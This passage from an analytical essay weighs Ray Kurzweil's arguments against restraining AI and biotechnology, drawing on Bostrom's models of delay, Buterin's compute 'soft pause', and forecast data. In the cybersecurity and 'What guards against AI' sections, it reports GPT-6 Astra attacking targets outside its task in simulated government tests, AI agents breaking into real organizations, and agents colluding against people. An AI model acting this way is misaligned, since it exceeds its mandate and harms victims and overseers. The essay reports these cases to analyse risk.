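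Kurzweil's worst case is a virus that kills nearly everyone it infects, whereas COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred. If cases of such a virus doubled every three days, as COVID cases did early on in some places, one case would become about two million in the 63 days Moderna took to go from choosing a vaccine sequence to giving the first injection. If nothing slowed it, the virus would run out of people to infect after about 99 days. At that point in the COVID timeline, vaccine trials had barely started. People would isolate, which would slow the spread, but a long incubation period would also delay the start of work on a vaccine.

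### The 2029 date

Kurzweil has done much better on AI itself. In 1999, he first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He recalls that Stanford then held a conference of a thousand people to discuss his prediction, and that they expected it to take a hundred years (quoted by RIA Novosti). That is only his memory, but many experts at the time did think such machines were very far off.

Forecasts made in 2026 are much closer to his. In July, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter kind that must pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median date for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation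 as 2050, compared with 2047 for forecasters with an outstanding record. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If the Stanford audience really expected human-level AI in 2099, the median expert forecast is now about fifty years closer to Kurzweil's, which hasn't changed. Cha reported in a Korean newspaper article, *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*, that Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that human-level AI would come by 2029 at the latest.

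Kurzweil has made several predictions for 2029, some much easier to meet than others. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73 percent of the time. The test in his bet with Kapor is harder, because three judges will each question the machine for two hours. His 2024 book goes further, and Business Standard quotes it as promising that AI will be "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human" by 2029. Taken literally, that includes plumbing and surgery, which would require robots, and robots are well behind chatbots. I expect him to win the bet or lose it narrowly, and to be wrong about the larger claim.

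Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark all say the Singularity has begun, nineteen years before Kurzweil's date. But Clark uses the word in Vinge's sense, for a time when AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. Kurzweil's version also requires people to merge with machines, which nobody has yet done.

He was also partly lucky, because AI did not advance the way he described. Engineers trained large neural networks on text and other data instead of copying the brain, and nobody has a working model of a whole human brain. Computing power also cost more than he forecast. A $700 graphics card sold in 2020 did about 30 trillion calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of the 10 quadrillion he had expected. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, that is a delay of nearly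 eight years. AI kept roughly to his schedule because companies spent many millions of dollars on computers for a single system. His success with AI is therefore weak evidence for his dates in fields where extra spending can't make up for a shortfall so easily.

### Whether the software precedent still holds

According to Cha, Kurzweil also said at the San Francisco conference that defences against harmful AI would grow more sophisticated along with it. His main evidence for such claims has always been computer viruses. The precedent held up fairly well for about twenty years after the 2005 book. Criminals shut down hospitals and pipelines, but the networks survived and people kept using them for more of their daily lives.

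The attackers' tools improved very quickly in 2026. In February OpenAI launched the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The framework's 2025 version reserved the "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

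The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, without being asked, through software the victims relied on. An older OpenAI model did this in 6.3 percent of runs. At those rates, ten runs would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one such attack with Astra, and a 48 percent chance with the older model. These were simulations, and the public version has safeguards, but AI agents from leading developers also broke into real organizations' computers that year.

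Defenders can use the same models to search their own programs for flaws before attackers do, and a flaw stays fixed once repaired everywhere. If the number of serious flaws is limited, defenders could eventually gain a large advantage over attackers. Kurzweil's test in 2005 was whether the damage was a small fraction of what people gain from computers, and in 2026 it was.

Still, two of the reasons he gave for the defenders' success have weakened. Reluctance to kill may restrain human attackers, but an AI agent that breaks into a system while pursuing some other goal may not have that reluctance. Knowledge also spreads less freely. In 2026 the developer of the most capable tool restricted access because it thought open access would help attackers too much.

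Deployment is a problem here, as it was with the vaccine. An AI might write a repair in an hour, but a hospital may need weeks to test and install it on machines it can't switch off. If attackers need one day to exploit a newly published flaw and the hospital needs thirty to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, and writing the repair faster hardly helps. I think the precedent still gives some support to Kurzweil's view of ordinary cybercrime, but very little to his hope that defenders will keep up with machines that can attack on their own initiative.

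### If AI is on time and the defences are late

If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and antiviral nanobots arrive between 2035 and 2045, people would live for six to sixteen years with very capable AI and no general defence against engineered viruses. If the chance of a catastrophic engineered outbreak were 1 percent a year, the risk over ten of those years would be nearly 10 percent.

AI would help both attackers and defenders during that time, but probably attackers more at first. Both need a design. An attacker also needs a modest laboratory and one successful release, while defenders have to test the design, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. AI is best at design, which was the quickest step in 2020.

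Kurzweil could reply that superhuman AI will invent the nanobots soon after it arrives, so the dangerous period will be short. Such an AI might well speed up design, factories and trials. But the defence he once expected to be in place before AI would then depend on the AI being friendly.

Preparing the slow parts of the defence in advance is safer than waiting for nanobots. Governments could stockpile good masks, clean the air in public buildings and keep vaccine factories ready to start at short notice. In 2005 Kurzweil asked for tens of billions of dollars a year for biological defence, which looks like one of his best recommendations. The United States has recently moved the other way. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to leave the World Health Organization, which Kurzweil wanted to strengthen. That August the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on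 mRNA vaccines like Moderna's.

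## Whether one can admit the danger and reject restraint

The lateness of the defences doesn't refute Kurzweil, because he could say that people who tried to hold the technology back would have been in even more danger. His case compares two risky courses and claims that one is less bad:

1. The danger is real. Engineered viruses, runaway nanobots or unfriendly AI could kill everyone.
2. Delay is costly. The same technologies could cure diseases and end poverty, so people suffer and die for every year they arrive late.
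3. Restraint fails or backfires. Only a totalitarian government could stop a whole field, and a partial ban would leave the work to the least responsible people.
4. Going ahead is safer. People who keep developing the technologies, spend heavily on defences and merge with AI are more likely to survive than people who try to stop.
5. People should therefore go ahead and accept only narrow limits.

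These claims can all be true. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent if people go ahead with good defences, and 25 percent if governments try to stop AI. The danger is then enormous, but trying to stop AI is still a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient can admit that the operation is dangerous and still be right to have it. Kurzweil therefore doesn't contradict himself, so his critics have to show that one of his premises is false.

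The premise about restraint combines three claims that Kurzweil makes at different times: that restraint is impossible, that it is harmful, and that too many lives would be lost to the delay. If a ban would raise the risk of extinction, that is reason enough to oppose it. If a ban is impossible, people who call for one waste their time but don't hurt anybody. Anyone judging restraint needs to weigh the lives lost to delay against the danger avoided only if restraint would at least partly work.

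### How a pause can cost lives if nothing can derail progress

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that regulation had little measurable effect on the trends he described, and that disputes like the one over stem cells are "like stones in a stream", with progress rushing around them. In the same book he blamed campaigners for the children who went blind while golden rice was delayed. These claims seem hard to reconcile, since the campaigners could have caused this harm only if opposition can slow progress.

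Kurzweil has a good answer to this. His curves describe totals, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and a total can stay on schedule while one crop or drug comes years late. Progress elsewhere doesn't help a patient who needs that drug. He says much the same about genetically modified crops, which he expects to prevail eventually, although the delay causes needless suffering. He thinks the timing of particular technologies can change even though the eventual outcome is more or less fixed.

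But if campaigners can delay a harmless crop for years, governments can presumably delay a dangerous kind of AI. The harm and benefit of a pause both depend on how long the delay lasts. A pause causes no deaths if it fails to delay AI at all. A one-year delay may cause many, but it also gives safety researchers another year to work.

To avoid this, Kurzweil has to argue that restraint slows the wrong people. A ban that stopped hospitals but not terrorists would harm patients without making anyone safer. That is quite plausible for genetics, where a small laboratory is enough, but much less plausible for the largest AI training runs, because only a few organizations can afford them and most of those would obey the law. The main exception is a foreign government that refuses to take part, so this defence depends on the coordination problem he raised in 2023.

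### What guards against AI

In Kurzweil's 2005 sequence, nanobots end the danger from viruses and AI ends the danger from nanobots, but nothing ends the danger from AI.

The best reply open to him is that the series can stop there because AI can police itself. Unlike a virus, an AI can be made to work against others of its kind by watching them, finding their plans and helping people resist them. If many AIs have similar ability and most have decent goals, they could keep a bad one in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. This doesn't require people to have merged with AI, which helps him because he now expects human-level AI some years before the merger.

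The argument depends on the AIs going wrong independently. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of having bad goals. If the chances are independent, most of the ten will be bad in only about one case in 7,000. But if engineers trained all ten by the same flawed method, so that they are either all good or all bad, the chance that all ten are bad is 10 percent, and having ten is no safer than having one.

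The real situation is somewhere in between. The leading companies use similar methods and data, and copies of a single model share all its faults. AIs can also work together against people, as the swarm of OpenAI agents did when it attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Companies could improve the odds by building the guards differently from the systems they guard and testing them first. They would then have to hold back a new AI until the guards were ready for it, which is a form of restraint, though probably one that sacrifices fairly little.

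### Why restrict a virus genome and not an AI model

Kurzweil and Joy wanted the genome of the 1918 influenza virus taken off the internet. Yet Kurzweil thinks any fundamental AI capability is very difficult to restrict usefully.

He can defend both views by applying the same test to each restriction: whether it prevents much harm while sacrificing few benefits. Hardly anyone needs the genome of a deadly virus, and the researchers who do could have applied for access. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, for everything from homework to drug design. Banning the models would sacrifice far more benefits, so it is reasonable to require a stronger justification for a ban.

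However, he and Joy asked for limits on publication, and AI companies face the same choice about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights and has suitable computers can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. A hospital can use the model over the internet without the weights, while the company refuses requests for help with viruses and cuts off customers who keep asking.

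If a model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, Kurzweil's reasons for withholding the influenza genome would apply even more strongly to the model's weights, because someone who reads a genome still has to know what to do with it. But he spoke in favor of open-source software in 2017, and in 2024 he wanted the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed". Letting everyone use a model through its maker would distribute the benefits but leave the maker in control. For the most dangerous models, he has to choose between openness and the caution he showed about influenza.

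This doesn't commit him to a pause in training, because a company can train a model and keep its weights secret. But a secret model can still endanger the public if it is stolen or the company loses control of it, so secrecy is enough only if the company can prevent both.

### Whether a narrow pause has the faults of a total ban

Kurzweil developed most of his arguments against restraint when the debate was about giving up whole fields. A six-month halt to the largest training runs wouldn't require a totalitarian government or stop work on vaccines, so he needs other reasons to reject it.

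He could argue that a narrow pause would have to widen over time. This is a serious objection, because governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computation as methods improve. Suppose they start at 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated. After ten years, or fifteen halvings, they would have to lower the limit by a factor of about 33,000, to 3 × 10²¹ operations. A single chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish a training run of that size in just under a year.

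Inspectors can find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. If better methods made one chip in a basement enough, they would have much more trouble finding it, and Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian government would begin to look reasonable. A ban would probably delay this by slowing the improvement of methods too. His argument is therefore quite strong against a ban of ten years or more, but very weak against one of six months.

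Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, and several of them apply even to a short one:

- It could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- It could exempt national security, which would move the work from civilian to military laboratories.
- Chips and methods could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
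- It could start as a brief moratorium and harden into a permanent ban.

These are better objections to a narrow pause than Kurzweil's complaint that the 2023 letter was vague. But they mostly concern how to design a pause, and governments could reduce several of the risks by fixing an end date and refusing exemptions. Bostrom finds some kinds of pause relatively attractive. In one, a developer with a lead could use part of it to take extra precautions, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. He also thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. That is fairly close to what the signers of the pause letter wanted, though it would start later and have a firmer end.

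### Trial and error in the market

Kurzweil wrote that people cannot rely on trial and error with existential risks, but market acceptance is itself a kind of trial and error.

He can answer that if AI advances in small steps, a flaw in a weak system does limited damage, and engineers can repair it before they build a stronger one. By the time an AI could kill everybody, they would have had years of practice on less dangerous systems. People made air travel safe in roughly this way, and it would be foolish to go straight to the most powerful system without practice.

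Whether one can admit the danger and reject restraint depends on how much the engineers learn at each step. If they take 100 steps towards superintelligence, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of an error that nobody can undo, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If they learn enough to halve the chance after every ten steps, the total falls to about 2 percent. But learning takes time, and a company that releases its next model before anyone understands the faults of the last one will be closer to 9.5 percent.

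We would learn more from the steps if a failed test could stop the next step. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model that works this way. An AI is ready to launch, but the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous it is. Safety work makes it less dangerous over time. Each time the risk has fallen by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The decision-maker launches when the results look good enough and otherwise waits.

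Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay before launch. In one scenario, where AI takes five years to arrive and safety work meanwhile cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, testing lengthens the average wait after AI arrives from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, where AI is ready at once, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but leaves the risk slightly higher, because the decision-maker can launch sooner if a system keeps passing. Kurzweil could adopt this policy and keep his step-by-step approach, but he would have to give up the idea that customers are good enough judges.

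### What a year's delay costs

A one-year delay to technology that could have prevented every death in 2005 would have broken even for people then alive if the delay cut the risk of extinction by about 0.85 percentage points. Today, about 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so if AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 points to break even.

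The result changes with the assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.375 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.075 points |
| Developers later make up half of the lost year | 0.375 points |
| After the delay, AI still has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone | 0.6 points |
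| AI would also have ended a 0.25 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 1 point |
| The delay lasts ten years | about 7.5 points |

Most realistic changes lower the figure. Even an AI that designed perfect medicines would need time to test them and get them to 8 billion people, so it would be unlikely to prevent even a tenth of deaths in its first year. Also, most people who die are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even cut would be about 0.19 points.

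Kurzweil's best argument here is probably the risk from other causes. If AI would help people stop engineered viruses, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such dangers against those of AI and finds that a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish people who want to survive should accept still larger risks. Better safety methods might then tempt them to launch sooner, which would offset the gain in safety. The same could happen with Kurzweil's defences if they made people feel safe enough to hurry.

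The case for a delay also depends on how large the danger is to begin with. Kurzweil said only that humanity's chances were better than even. If the risk from AI alone were 40 percent, a year's delay would be justified if it removed one fiftieth of the danger. At 5 percent, it would have to remove 15 percent of the danger, and at 1 percent, three quarters. At 0.5 percent, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay. Kurzweil can therefore admit the danger and consistently reject restraint, but the more danger he admits, the harder it is for him to reject a delay.

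None of this shows that a delay would lower the risk enough. Nobody has a good estimate of how much safer a year's delay would make AI, and the benefit would depend on what researchers did with the time.

### Bostrom on delay, in 2003 and 2026

The calculation leaves out everyone who isn't born yet. Bostrom (2003) counts them in *Astronomical Waste*, which at first makes delay look terrible. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If a lifetime is about a century, every second of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

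But extinction would lose all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could cause a delay of only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk by only about one part in a billion to break even, which is several million times less than the 0.75 percentage points above.

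This is a problem for Kurzweil because he shares much of the hope behind it. In 2005 he looked forward to a time when intelligence from Earth would spread through the cosmos and the universe would "wake up". Anyone who cares about that future has a very strong reason to be careful in reaching it. His argument about patients works best for people who care only about those alive today.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers the view that the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view there is no simple answer, because a person has to balance the chance of dying in a catastrophe against the chance of dying of old age before the new technology arrives.

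Bostrom works this out in the 2026 paper, and his results are much closer to Kurzweil's position. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence goes well, everybody would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and so live about 1,400 more years. Launching at once then gives people a longer expected life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, people should still accept a risk of up to 33 percent.

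These startling figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, which few people propose, so they are little help in judging a pause. When Bostrom considers waiting while safety research continues, he finds that waiting is often better. If the risk is 20 percent and research halves it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. He finds that the best delay is short or zero when the risk is low, or when research makes so little progress that waiting is useless.

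Bostrom assumes that each person has a one in 40 chance of dying in any year, which matches a remaining life of 40 years. But the actual chance this year is about 0.75 percent, because most people are young and the risk rises steeply with age. At Bostrom's rate, about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the true number. This overstates how many lives would be lost by waiting. The table compares his results with what his formula gives at the actual death rate.

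| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Best delay, Bostrom | Best delay at a 0.75 percent death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column somewhat overstates the longer delays, because people now alive will grow older and die at a higher rate. Still, the change from eight months to about a decade shows how much the case for speed can depend on one convenient assumption. Bostrom also shows that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

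His advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause before using it fully, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. The best pause in his examples is often between a few months and a few years. He notes that the right date differs from person to person. The old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting. Kurzweil is 78, and roughly one American man in twenty of that age dies within a year, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about five percentage points to be in his own interest. Younger people would bear more of the risk and lose less from delay, though this does not refute his reasoning.

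In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair reaction to the 97 percent figure on its own, but less fair to the whole paper, since Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. A reader who counts those generations can accept all his equations and still want a very long delay.

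### Bostrom on the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He agrees with Kurzweil that people will probably develop every important technology eventually if science continues. But he thinks they can influence the order, and that their survival may depend on it.

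Kurzweil wants governments to spend heavily on protection, but he is much less willing to slow the dangerous technology down. If very capable AI is due ten years before good defences against engineered viruses, people can speed up the defences, delay the AI or do some of each. Someone who rules out delay has to make up all ten years by developing vaccines and nanobots faster, and these have been the slow part so far.

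Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world" considers a case that Kurzweil tends to avoid. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb at home by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, nobody could have built a defence in time. He thinks a civilization that drew such a ball could survive only with extremely thorough policing, probably including mass surveillance, and much stronger global government.

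Both men therefore think that strict control of technology might require something close to a police state. Kurzweil rejects the control for that reason, but Bostrom thinks people might have to accept it, terrible as it would be, if the alternative is extinction. He doesn't claim that anyone has yet invented a technology that would by default destroy civilization. Their underlying disagreement is about whether defence can always catch up. Kurzweil's evidence is that it has done so with computer viruses, but past success can't show that no future technology will defeat it.

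### Buterin's brake

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to Kurzweil in temperament. He likes technology, distrusts concentrated power and wants people to build defences faster. In Buterin (2025), *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, he describes his programme as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration", or d/acc, and Kurzweil could agree with almost all of it.

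But Buterin doubts that defence will be enough if superintelligence comes quickly, so he also discusses two kinds of restraint. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, one is to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The other is a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, which would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years to give humanity time to prepare. If the computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every year, a 90 percent cut would set it back a little over three years, and a 99 percent cut nearly seven.

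Buterin sketches a scheme in which large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from several international bodies, and would stop without them. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could keep its own machines running while everyone else's stopped. He treats this as a stronger measure to use if liability isn't enough.

One critic objected that a cut on this scale was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is a good answer to Kurzweil too, since a planetary immune system of nanobots would also be hard to build. The plan does have a serious gap, because a country that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out. Governments would also have to get it into the chips years before they needed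 it.

When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres in 2026, Buterin disagreed and said that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better, as Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. He would rather people be able to restrict AI in an emergency than slow its development now. Kurzweil could accept such a cut without giving up his belief in progress, because it would be temporary and would not affect personal computers, but he would have to give up the claim that going ahead with defences is always the safer course.

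### How Kurzweil differs from effective accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its supporters agree with Kurzweil that delay causes deaths and that markets guide technology better than governments do. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls deaths that result from holding AI back "a form of murder", and names Kurzweil among its "patron saints". But accelerationists mostly dismiss the danger of extinction as a fantasy or an excuse for control, and a few don't mind if machines replace people. Kurzweil signed the statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he wants human values to survive. He also accepts safety rules, limits on publishing dangerous genomes and, at least in 2005, temporary moratoriums. The AI break-ins of 2026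 are therefore evidence against people who denied the danger, but Kurzweil had already admitted it. Evidence that a well-designed limit can work would weaken his position more.
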